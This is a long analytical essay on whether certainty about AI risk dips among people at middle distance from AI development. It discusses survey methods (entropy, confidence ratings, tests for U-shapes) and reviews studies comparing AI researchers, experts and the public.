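Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, reached a seemingly different answer. They found that the people most opposed to scientific consensus knew the least but thought they knew the most. *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022) describes the five studies. In the first two, 3,249 American adults each gave their view on one of seven subjects, including vaccination, genetically modified food, nuclear power and evolution. They rated their understanding of it from vague to thorough, then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general. People who opposed the consensus more strongly rated their understanding higher and answered fewer questions correctly.

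People may claim knowledge in a survey just to defend their side. To test this, Light and colleagues let 1,173 people bet on whether they would score above average on a knowledge test, and stronger opponents of the scientific consensus tended to earn less. Since they were willing to risk money, at least some of their overconfidence was probably sincere. Two more studies, of 501 and 695 people, found similar patterns for Covid-19 vaccines and for measures such as masks. But Light told Dolan that the pattern did not hold for every issue, and climate change was a notable exception. Opposition to the consensus was also less closely tied to ignorance when the subject was politically polarised.

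Lackner and colleagues found the most overconfidence among people with intermediate knowledge, while Light and colleagues found it among those who knew least. Much of the conflict comes from how each team sorted its respondents. Lackner's team grouped people by knowledge and compared their attitudes, while Light's team arranged them by attitude and compared their knowledge. Both results can be true of the same population. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 get three questions out of ten right, 600 get six and 200 get nine. If 20, 72 and 2 of them, respectively, strongly oppose some piece of accepted science, the opponents average 5.4 right answers and everyone else averages 6.1. The opponents know less on average, yet strong opposition is most common in the middle group, at 12 percent, compared with 10 percent in the lowest-scoring group and 1 percent in the highest.

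The teams also measured confidence in different things. Light's team asked participants to rate their understanding of one disputed subject, while Lackner's team inferred confidence from whether respondents answered general questions or declined to. Someone can be sure that they understand vaccines and still say "don't know" when asked how lasers work.

Francisco and colleagues had already considered why their result differed from earlier American work, including a study by Fernbach, Light and others. They pointed out that those studies covered polarising issues, on which people with strong opinions probably believe they are well informed. Some opponents may know the scientific consensus but refuse to give it as the right answer. The European interviews also ended in 2005, before social media could spread much misinformation.

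Confidence may also depend on how strongly people feel, whichever side they take. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, found high confidence at both extremes. The survey covered more than 2,000 British adults, according to the University of Bath's *Attitude towards science depends on what you think you know* (2023). Strong supporters of science tended to understand it better, while strong opponents tended to be overconfident. That comparison requires questions with known answers. There is no settled answer on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so a similar survey could identify confident people on both sides but could not yet show whose confidence was justified.

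### What people know about AI

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, generally found that people who understood AI less were keener to use it. Yet 64 percent of the 301 people they surveyed online predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

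The first study compared 27 countries. Each doubling of a country's AI talent score was associated with about six percentage points less enthusiasm for AI products, or a little under four after controlling for differences in human development. The second study gave 234 American undergraduates a 25-question test about AI and asked how far they would let a chatbot do their written assignments. Ten more correct answers were associated with a drop of about half a point on a five-point scale. Tully and colleagues attribute the effect to a sense of magic, arguing that people who don't know how a program can write a love poem feel more awe when it does, and that this awe makes them want to use it. When a task didn't seem to need distinctly human qualities, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

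In a study of 1,000 people by Tully and colleagues, those who knew less about AI were slightly more willing to adopt it, but they also rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Their willingness to use AI did not mean they were calm about its risks. The study did not measure how sure people were of these views, so its results can't place anyone on MacKenzie's vertical axis. In a summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), Tully and colleagues warn that people with low AI literacy may overestimate what it can do. That may be true of some users, but on average this group rated AI as less capable than better-informed people did.

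Other researchers have usually found that people are not very good at judging how much they know about AI. Markus and colleagues, who developed a test of AI competence in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), cite earlier findings that self-rated and tested AI literacy are often unrelated or only weakly related. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan 25 test questions and 15 self-ratings, and also found a low correlation. They sorted the teachers into six profiles. Some teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves and some were about right. One group with no training in AI literacy scored low and also rated themselves low, which makes them more like Ana than like the overconfident novice described in popular psychology.

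A smaller classroom study, *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), found that students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to do worse on a test, with a correlation of −0.39. The result was not statistically significant, and the reported figures suggest that only about a dozen students took part. Using AI may also make self-assessment harder. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that Fernandes and colleagues found that when people use AI, how well they judge their performance can become disconnected from how well they perform.

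Studies like these can also make people look more overconfident than they are by subtracting a test score from a self-rating. Suppose two teachers know equally much and both expect 15 right answers out of 25, but one is unlucky and scores 12 while the other is lucky and scores 18. Subtraction makes the first look overconfident by three points and the second underconfident by three, although they differ only in luck. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of how Canadian adults might judge their country's AI strategy, rejected difference scores for this reason. The same problem affects the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that the least competent people overestimate themselves most, whenever researchers base it on such scores.

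### Knowledge and social position

None of these studies sampled people by their place in the production of knowledge, as MacKenzie did. Colonel MacLaren, who trusted that the Air Force had done its work properly, and Garwin, who doubted the test results, would presumably both have done very well in any public quiz on missiles, and Goldwater probably would have too. Almost everyone in MacKenzie's diagram would be at the top of a scale of public knowledge. An economist who writes about AI likewise knows far more about it than most survey respondents, but is still at middle distance from the laboratories. The finding that lay people with middling quiz scores are overconfident therefore doesn't establish that the economist is overconfident.

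The studies also measure different outcomes. Psychologists can tell who was overconfident on a quiz because they know the correct answers. MacKenzie had no way to check how accurate the missiles would be in a war and compared only how much doubt people expressed.

The beginner's bubble could explain some of the confidence at middle distance, alongside the loyalties that MacKenzie described. An investor who has used a chatbot for a month, or a philosopher who has read a few technical papers, has about as much evidence to work from as someone who has diagnosed a few zombie patients. A newly hired engineer may be in the same position. A researcher could separate the two explanations by following people over time. Certainty that comes from partial knowledge should weaken as people learn more, even if they keep the same job, while certainty that comes from loyalty should change when they move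 to a new employer, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

Feedback also matters, because further cases checked the beginners' theories. Engineers who test AI systems often get such feedback, when a model fails at something they expected it to do, but nobody gets it about a catastrophe that has not happened. If the bubble explains much of the confidence at middle distance, engineers and commentators should differ more in their confidence about what today's models can do than about whether a future model will lead to disaster.

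## How to measure certainty and distance in opinions about AI

To check whether opinions about AI form a trough, a researcher has to choose a claim, put people in order of their distance from the work, and measure how much each of them doubts the claim. MacKenzie made these choices informally as he worked through his interviews. In a survey they have to be explicit, because any of them can produce a false trough or hide a real one.

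### Choosing the claim

Suppose a researcher asks an engineer at an AI company, a columnist and a shopkeeper how likely three statements are to be true. The answers here are invented:

| Statement | Engineer | Columnist | Shopkeeper | Doubt as distance increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model refuses dangerous requests, as its maker says | 60% | 95% | 50% | Falls, then rises |
| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 50% | Rises steadily |
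| AI risk is overblown | 90% | 50% | 80% | Rises, then falls |

Doubt is greatest at 50 percent and smallest near 0 or 100, so only the first statement gives a trough. The engineer's answers are consistent, because someone who has watched a model fail its tests can doubt the maker's description and still be fairly sure that AI won't cause human extinction.

The first statement is closest to MacKenzie's case because it is a developer's claim about a product that some people test and others rely on. The third is a poor survey question because respondents have to compare the danger with how much other people worry about it. Two people could both put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still disagree about whether the risk is overblown, if one thinks the public is panicking and the other thinks hardly anyone has noticed.

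Questions about extinction also differ from one survey to the next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three versions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third set a limit of 100 years. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the first version for an audience at Harvard, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead covers an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population.

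A consistent person can't give a narrower claim a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent with no time limit and at 5 percent within a century. The second answer looks more certain because it is closer to zero, but both answers reflect the same beliefs. If engineers answered the question with a deadline and professors answered the one without, the engineers could look more certain for that reason alone.

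### Putting people in order

A survey might count all four of the following people as AI experts. A safety researcher at a leading AI company tests models before release. A professor of machine learning understands the methods but has no access to the inner workings of the most capable models. A software engineer builds products on a company's model but knows little about how the company trained it. A journalist covers the AI companies and talks to their staff every week.

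Collins and Evans distinguish several kinds of expertise that help to show how far each person is from the work. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field, while those with interactional expertise know enough to hold an interesting conversation with its practitioners, as a sociologist may after long fieldwork. Referred expertise comes from having contributed to a related field, and they use it to explain how a manager can run a large physics project without being able to do most of the physics. The safety researcher has contributory expertise about frontier models, the professor has referred expertise and the journalist has interactional expertise. That would put the professor closer to the work than the journalist. But the journalist may hear about a failed safety test months before the professor does, so the journalist is closer if distance depends on contacts.

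The result can depend on which group is placed in the middle. Suppose average doubt, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 among safety researchers, 0.4 among professors and 0.6 among journalists. If the professors are in the middle, doubt falls and then rises, as MacKenzie would expect. If the journalists are in the middle, doubt falls all the way, as Collins would expect.

The software engineer is harder to place. MacKenzie's diagram would put the engineer in the trough, as someone who relies on a technology without producing knowledge about it. But users can know things that specialists don't, and Lahsen found that producers and users overlap in climate modelling. Collins and Evans discuss Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there and had kept flocks near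 the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice, although the farmers had more expertise in some respects. An engineer who has watched a model mishandle thousands of customers' requests may likewise know more about some of its faults than the people who trained it.

Even the safety researcher's place depends on the claim. Someone who tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests produces knowledge about that question. For extinction, the relevant knowledge may include theories about how systems much more capable than today's would behave. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety. If familiarity with those ideas determines distance, some philosophers are closer to the subject than some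 engineers who train models. A sceptic could reply that people who already thought AI dangerous developed many of the ideas, so familiarity with them partly measures allegiance.

If a survey records people's work, access to models, contacts and employers separately, researchers can compare several ways of ranking them by distance from AI development without choosing one in advance. A trough that appears under every reasonable ranking is much better evidence than one that depends on whether professors are ranked closer than journalists.

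### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

For a yes-or-no claim, the simplest measure of certainty is how close a person's probability is to 0 or 1. Binary entropy, a formula from information theory, turns this into a single number:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

Here p is the probability the person gives the claim, and H is their uncertainty in bits. The term −log2 p is how surprised the person would be if the claim turned out true, and −log2(1−p) is how surprised they would be if it turned out false. H is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is. Someone at 50 percent would get one bit of surprise either way, so H is 1, its maximum. Someone at 1 percent would get 6.6 bits if the claim turned out true, but they think this is very unlikely, and they would get almost none if it turned out false, so H is only 0.08.

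A person who gives a probability of 99 percent also scores 0.08. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both would have an entropy close to zero.

A researcher can easily lose this information by averaging too soon. In this invented example, group A has five members and group B is evenly split:

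| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5, 10, 20, 40 and 50% | Half say 1%, half say 99% |
| Group mean | 25% | 50% |
| Entropy of the group mean | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Average individual entropy | 0.69 bits | 0.08 bits |

The individual entropies in group A are 0.29, 0.47, 0.72, 0.97 and 1, which average 0.69. Everyone in group B is nearly certain, although the group's mean of 50 percent suggests complete doubt. The difference between the last two rows, 0.12 bits for A and 0.92 for B, comes from members disagreeing with one another. Because the certainty trough is about each person's doubt rather than disagreement within a group, a researcher has to calculate each person's entropy before averaging. This is impossible with surveys that report only group averages.

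Economists have long had to deal with the same confusion between uncertainty and disagreement. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used American surveys in which forecasters gave both a best guess and a set of probabilities for inflation and economic growth. The spread of the best guesses tended to understate how uncertain the forecasters were. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) explains the exact relationship for numerical forecasts. If a researcher pools everyone's probability distributions, the variance of the result is the average variance of the individual distributions (individual uncertainty) plus the variance of their means (disagreement).

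How much people disagree and how uncertain each of them is don't have to change together. In the survey data analysed in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), forecasters disagreed more when inflation was below the central bank's target, but each remained as confident as before. In the model described in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), people's forecasts converge on the same long-run average as their information gets older, so they disagree less even though each has become less certain. Members of the public who have all read the same few articles about AI might agree with one another for a similar reason.

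### What a probability leaves out

Two people can both put the chance of extinction at 5 percent even if one has thought about it for years and the other is guessing. Entropy gives them the same score, although the guesser might move to 30 percent after one conversation. It also gives the highest possible score to someone who is quite sure that a coin is fair. A survey can deal with this by including one question about the probability and another about how firmly the person holds it.

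Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, then rated their confidence in that answer from 1, a pure guess, to 5, a "firm, unchangeable view". Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02. Confidence rose most, by 0.8, among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so their levels of probability and confidence can't represent the public's.

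People whose probabilities rose also tended to say they had become more confident, though some of them could have become less certain as measured by entropy. If someone moved from the 5–20 percent range to the 20–40 percent range, their entropy would rise from about 0.54 bits to 0.88, taking the middle of each range. A study of the trough should report both entropy and self-reported confidence, because a pattern in one may not appear in the other.

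Answers about small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, college graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. The examples may have lowered these answers, and the percentage format may have inflated the earlier ones. The entropy of the median answer fell from 0.29 bits to almost zero without any new evidence about extinction, so groups that answered in different formats can't be compared.

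### Intervals, "don't know" and hedging

For questions with a numerical answer, such as the year when AI will be able to do most jobs, the width of a person's interval is a natural measure of certainty. Someone who answers 2030 to 2035 is surer than someone who answers 2030 to 2080, if both were asked for a range with the same chance of containing the answer. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares asking forecasters to divide probability among ranges set by the researcher with asking them to name quantiles, such as the year by which they think there is a 10 percent chance that the event will have happened. Intervals are of little use for yes-or-no claims, although someone who says that the chance of extinction is "between 1 and 30 percent" has at least shown that their estimate is not firm.

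A "don't know" option is useful for people who have never thought about AI risk, since they would have to invent an opinion if forced to choose a number. Some will still answer 50 percent when they mean that they have no idea. Psychologists call the excess of 50 percent answers the fifty-fifty blip. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that the blip was weaker when people received probabilities as numbers, with or without words, than when they received words alone. A researcher could count each "don't know" as one bit of entropy, but some people who give that answer may think extinction is unlikely and not want to say how unlikely. Reporting the share of "don't know" answers separately is safer.

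Hedging is often the only measure of certainty available for speeches and articles. A researcher can count words such as "may" and "probably", but the count depends on the setting as well as the speaker. Scientists hedge by convention in journals, and an editor may cut the same qualifications from a newspaper column. The words are also vague. Kestin and Soares's survey labelled 5–20 percent "unlikely" and 20–40 percent "possible but unlikely", so someone who calls a catastrophe unlikely in an interview could mean either range. Hedging may show that one person sounds surer than another in the same newspaper, but it is weak evidence for comparing the certainty of engineers' papers with that of columnists' articles.

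### Testing for a dip

Finding a trough requires at least three groups in a known order by distance. A difference in doubt between only two groups fits MacKenzie's account, Collins's and many others equally well. In a trough, the middle group has less doubt than both the near group and the far group, and both differences must be large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Researchers who measure distance numerically often test for a trough by fitting a quadratic curve, y = ax + bx², and checking whether b is statistically significant. A significant b is weak evidence of a trough because it shows only that a curve fits better than a straight line. If doubt fell steeply and then leveled off, as in Collins's account, the quadratic would still turn upward somewhere. Simonsohn (2017) points out in *Two-lines* that the test can indicate a U-shape when the true relationship is the logarithm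 of x, which never stops rising. In the worst cases, according to the published version, *Two Lines*, the test finds a false U-shape every time.

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) discusses a study in which 188 workers rated how much they used AI from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The fitted curve peaked at 4.5, which suggested that using AI beyond that point made people less creative. But 38 percent of the workers scored from 1 up to 2, and fewer than 10 percent scored from 6 to 7. The curve rose steeply among the many light users and then flattened, and a quadratic that flattens must eventually turn down. When Simonsohn removed the light users, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data. A survey of opinions about AI could easily have the same problem if it included thousands of people from the public at one end and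 a few dozen laboratory engineers at the other. The public's answers could then create an apparent rise in doubt among the engineers.

Simonsohn's two-lines test looks at each side separately. As the documentation for *twolines*, a program that runs the test, explains, it works in four steps:

1. Fit a flexible curve to the data and find its most extreme point away from the ends.
2. Use that point to set a first break between low and high values of distance, then adjust the break with a procedure that Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood", which gives more data to the weaker side at the expense of the stronger.
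3. Estimate the average slope on each side with its own straight line. The lines don't have to meet.
4. Conclude that there is a U-shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant.

A certainty trough requires doubt to fall with distance on the near side and rise on the far side. When Simonsohn applied the test to the creativity data, the U-shape was far from significant (p = 0.81). The test needs standard errors that allow the amount of noise to differ between the two sides. Simonsohn reports that without them, one example produced false positives about 20 percent of the time. This matters for opinions about AI because lab engineers' answers may vary much less than the public's.

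The test also needs distance on a scale, such as hours per week spent training or testing models. Job titles give only an order, and numbering them 1 to 4 would assume that the gap between a safety researcher and a professor equals the gap between a professor and a journalist. The Mack–Wolfe test needs only ordered groups, so a researcher could use it to check whether certainty peaks in the middle. But its alternative hypothesis, as RDocumentation describes it, requires only one strict difference between groups. Collins's pattern, in which certainty rises from the laboratories to the commentators and then stays level, would therefore satisfy it. Comparing near with middle and middle with far separately tests for a peak more directly.

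### Results for and against a trough

These results would support a trough:

- On the same claim, average individual entropy is clearly higher among people who build and test AI than in the middle-distance group, and clearly higher among outsiders than in the middle.
- The dip remains when the researcher changes the order of disputed groups, or uses stated confidence instead of entropy.
- The middle-distance group is split between near-certain alarm and near-certain dismissal, while producers and outsiders mostly give probabilities further from 0 and 1. The group's average might be 50 percent, but its members would be in the trough.

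These would count against one:

- Doubt falls with distance and stays low, rises all the way or hardly changes, in a sample large enough to have detected a dip.
- Producers are as sure as commentators when both answer the same question.
- The dip appears in the entropy of group averages but not in the average entropy of individuals.

Failing to find a significant dip would mean little if only 20 laboratory engineers had answered, because the near side of the curve would depend on so few people. If there were a dip overall but it vanished among people with no money or reputation at stake, that would support the shape of the curve but suggest that allegiance causes it rather than distance.

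## Surveys that compare AI researchers with the public

Several surveys have compared AI researchers with the public. Two groups are too few to reveal a trough, but they can show whether people near the research are more doubtful than people far from it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite MacKenzie's prediction that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step away. They conclude that their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people far from the research have fewer doubts about it.

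### Who answered the University College London survey

The team studies science and technology at University College London (UCL). It looked for authors on arXiv because both academics and people in companies use it. Researchers post papers on this website, often before a journal has accepted them. The team collected 165,226 names from 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

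O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3 percent of those invited, and the analysis includes 4,260, or 4.3 percent. Low rates are common when researchers email strangers and offer no payment. The authors accept that people interested in the questions were probably more likely to reply, and such people may also have firmer opinions than their colleagues.

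About 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23 percent, fewer than a thousand people, worked in industry or the public sector, and the results do not separate out those who train the largest models. Some respondents were scientists who apply AI tools in other fields, or social scientists who study AI. The sample therefore mixes producers with users, although three-quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI.

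### What the researchers worried about

The team published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Researchers were far more positive about AI than the public was. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54 percent of researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were roughly equal and 9 percent saw more risks. In a 2023 official survey that the team used for comparison, 28 percent of the UK public saw more risks than benefits. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. The three harms that both groups chose most often were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

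The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). About 126 people (3.4 percent) were most worried about existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Another 4.0 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act according to human values and stay under human control.

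Among the researchers, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent chose neither. The term usually means AI that can match humans at most tasks, but the questionnaire did not define it or give a date.

Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. More of them named hype (7 percent against 4 percent) or jobs (9 percent against 7 percent) as their main worry, and hardly any named the environment. Karanam, who sorted most of the team's survey answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share named existential risk in industry and academia.

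Researchers' beliefs about AGI made more difference to this worry than where they worked. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent versus 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent versus 10 percent). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### Variety among researchers and doubt within each one

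O'Donovan and colleagues write that "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". Their evidence is the wide range of hopes and fears in the answers. But people can disagree while each is sure of their own view. Some of the written answers sound very sure, such as one researcher's reply that their greatest worry was "Nothing, it's just a software." None of the published results measures how sure anyone was.

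The AGI question comes closest to measuring certainty. Half the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, which, taken literally, means they have no doubt that it will arrive. The quarter who neither agreed nor disagreed may have been undecided, or may have thought the term too vague to argue about. We can't tell whether a quarter is a lot, because the paper reports no answers to this question from a group further from the research.

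To support Collins, the survey would also need a more distant group that is surer than the researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues clearly have such a group in mind when they complain, in a passage of the 2025 report quoted by Tech Brew, that researchers' views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". They say some of these people lead AI companies, while others are evangelists or self-proclaimed experts. Many of them would belong in MacKenzie's middle-distance group, beside the managers of the missile programme. The team may well be right that these people sound surer than researchers do, but it did not survey them.

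The public was the only distant group the team could compare with researchers, and it was less sure than they were. Asked whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on other people's text and images, 25 percent of the public answered "don't know", against 5 percent of researchers. On risks and benefits, the three reported answers account for 96 percent of researchers but only 85 percent of the public, and most of the rest presumably did not know. Collins would expect the public to be more sure than researchers. The result is consistent with MacKenzie's curve, since he did not claim that doubt was equally high at both ends.

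### A greatest worry is not a probability

Karanam's article is subtitled *Our survey suggests not*, and O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 percent who named existential risk as a corrective to the media attention it gets. The figure shows that few researchers put this risk first, but not how likely the others think it is. A researcher might put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation, because it is already happening. Another might put the chance at 1 percent and name extinction, because nothing else would be as bad. Both answers are reasonable, but only the second researcher would be counted as worried about extinction, even though the first thinks it ten times as likely.

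The size of the category also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It used 51 codes and could assign up to three to each answer. Karanam points out that existential risk was outside the top ten. But alignment and control, "advanced AI", unspecified fears about safety, and the loss of human agency each had a separate code. If no answer was coded for both existential risk and alignment, the two together would come to 7.4 percent, slightly more than jobs. Adding the other three could bring the total to 12 percent. Most researchers would still have named something else, but the gap between this group of fears and the leading worries would disappear.

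O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They criticise the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides uncertainty and variety. They have a point about variety, since a questionnaire that only asks about extinction can't show that people are worried about hype. However, their own question reveals even less about each person's doubt than a probability would. An answer of "50 percent" at least shows that the respondent doesn't know, whereas "misinformation" gives no indication of their uncertainty, which is what MacKenzie's vertical axis measures.

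The survey is also getting old. Tech Brew noted in April 2025 that the team had collected responses before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers may have become more worried since then, more certain, or both.

### Ambivalent scientists and ambiguous ones

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a similar comparison in 2025, based on a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao's 2022 doctoral dissertation, describes the same survey. In March and April 2022, Bao emailed researchers at American institutions who had written AI papers and asked them how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, such as improving people's health or displacing workers, on a seven-point scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". The public's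 answers came from 2,700 American adults, whom Bao, Krause and colleagues had already sorted into groups in *Whose AI?*. Those answers dated from early 2020, two years before the scientists' answers, and both surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT.

Bao and the co-authors used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people whose answers follow similar patterns. O’Donovan and colleagues quote the published results:

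| Class | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous (middling risks and benefits) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive (low risks, high benefits) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (high risks, low benefits) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent (low risks and low benefits) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

A scientist can be ambivalent about AI without being unsure about its effects. Someone who is certain that AI will improve health and equally certain that it will put people out of work has mixed feelings about it. The large ambivalent class is therefore evidence that many scientists expect AI to have big effects, both good and bad, but not that they are unsure.

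Ambiguity is closer to doubt, because people in this class tended to choose "somewhat likely", the middle of the scale, where an undecided person would probably end up. By that measure the public was more doubtful than the scientists, again the opposite of what Collins would expect. But the middle of a scale also attracts people who have no opinion or just want to finish the questionnaire. In the dissertation's analysis, Bao also merged "likely", "very likely" and "certain" into one category, so the classes there could not distinguish a firm prediction from a tentative one.

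The size of the ambiguous class also varies considerably with the method. When Bao analysed the two samples separately for the dissertation, 9 percent of scientists and 8 percent of the public were ambiguous, although another 24 percent of the public fell into a class called "tepid". Bao warned that separate analyses made it hard to keep the labels consistent and suggested pooling the samples in future. The 17-point gap in ambiguity is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two groups. The size of the ambivalent class changed less, at 41 percent of scientists and 29 percent of the public.

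In Bao's data, scientists and the public on average thought the risks about equally likely. They gave almost identical scores to the chance that AI would displace workers (5.0 and 5.1 out of 7) or give some people too much power (5.2 and 5.1). They differed over benefits, such as strengthening the American economy, which scientists scored at 5.2 and the public at 3.7. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the variety among researchers with the narrowness of public debate. They may be right about the debate, but the scientists Bao surveyed disagreed with one another slightly less than members of the public did. Their ratings were less spread out on eight of the ten effects and equally spread on the other two.

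Bao also compared scientists from different fields. Life scientists, many of whom presumably use AI methods that other people developed, rated both the risks and the benefits as less likely than computer scientists did. Even if they count as a middle-distance group, their lower ratings don't show whether they were more certain, since "very unlikely" can be as confident an answer as "very likely". Although all the scientists had published on AI, their opinions also differed by political views, with more liberal scientists more likely to be sceptical than ambivalent.

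One of Bao's questions was about uncertainty, though it did not measure how sure scientists were of their own forecasts. Asked whether AI applications would have unintended consequences, scientists averaged 4.3 out of 5, and even those with the most favourable view of AI averaged 3.9. Many producers seem willing to acknowledge this sort of uncertainty, but people can expect surprises and still be confident in their own predictions.

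### Who says "not sure"

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults in 2024. Respondents could say that they were not sure, which gave them a more direct way to express doubt. The shares below come from Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* and a companion chapter in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

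| Question | Public not sure | Experts not sure |
|---|---|---|
| What effect will AI have on the United States over 20 years? | 16% | 6% |
| Is AI more likely to harm or benefit you personally? | 33% | 9% |
| Would AI do better or worse than people at customer service? | 16% | 4% |
| Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 16% | 21% |

On the first three questions, the public was 2.5 to 4 times as likely as the experts to be unsure. This resembles the European quizzes in which the best-informed people said "don't know" least often. On the last question, the experts were more likely to be unsure. That question is about what politicians will do, and knowing how to train a model does little to help predict that. Experts may also have thought harder about what regulation would involve. Since the same people can look more or less certain than the public depending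 on the question, it makes little sense to call AI experts generally doubtful or confident.

A question about harm gives the clearest contrast. Among American adults, 35 percent thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, and 18 percent thought it unlikely. Among experts, 20 percent thought it likely and 46 percent unlikely. Two-thirds of the experts therefore leaned one way or the other, compared with about half of the public. This is some evidence against the idea that people close to the technology avoid firm predictions, but "unlikely" covers everything from mild doubt to near-certainty that the harm won't happen, and major harm could mean much less than extinction.

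Experts' answers in Pew's survey, like those in UCL's, differed by employer. Sixty-three percent of industry experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 55 percent of university experts. The gap was much wider on confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, with 39 percent of industry experts and 60 percent of university experts having little or none. Yet the two groups had similar views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively. If industry experts were just more trusting or optimistic in general, they would probably have been more confident in the government too. Loyalty to an employer explains the pattern better, although people who already trusted the companies may have been more willing to work for them.

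The experts' predictions about AI's impact on the country differed more by gender than by sector, although gender has nothing to do with distance. 63 percent of the men predicted a positive impact, compared with 36 percent of the women. In UCL's sample, 81 percent of respondents were men. A survey could easily find a difference between two groups of experts that comes from the proportion of women in each.

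In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) also found that experts were more optimistic than the public. They asked both groups about 71 ways AI might develop over the next decade. These ranged from algorithms that tutor students to machines that destroy humanity, according to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

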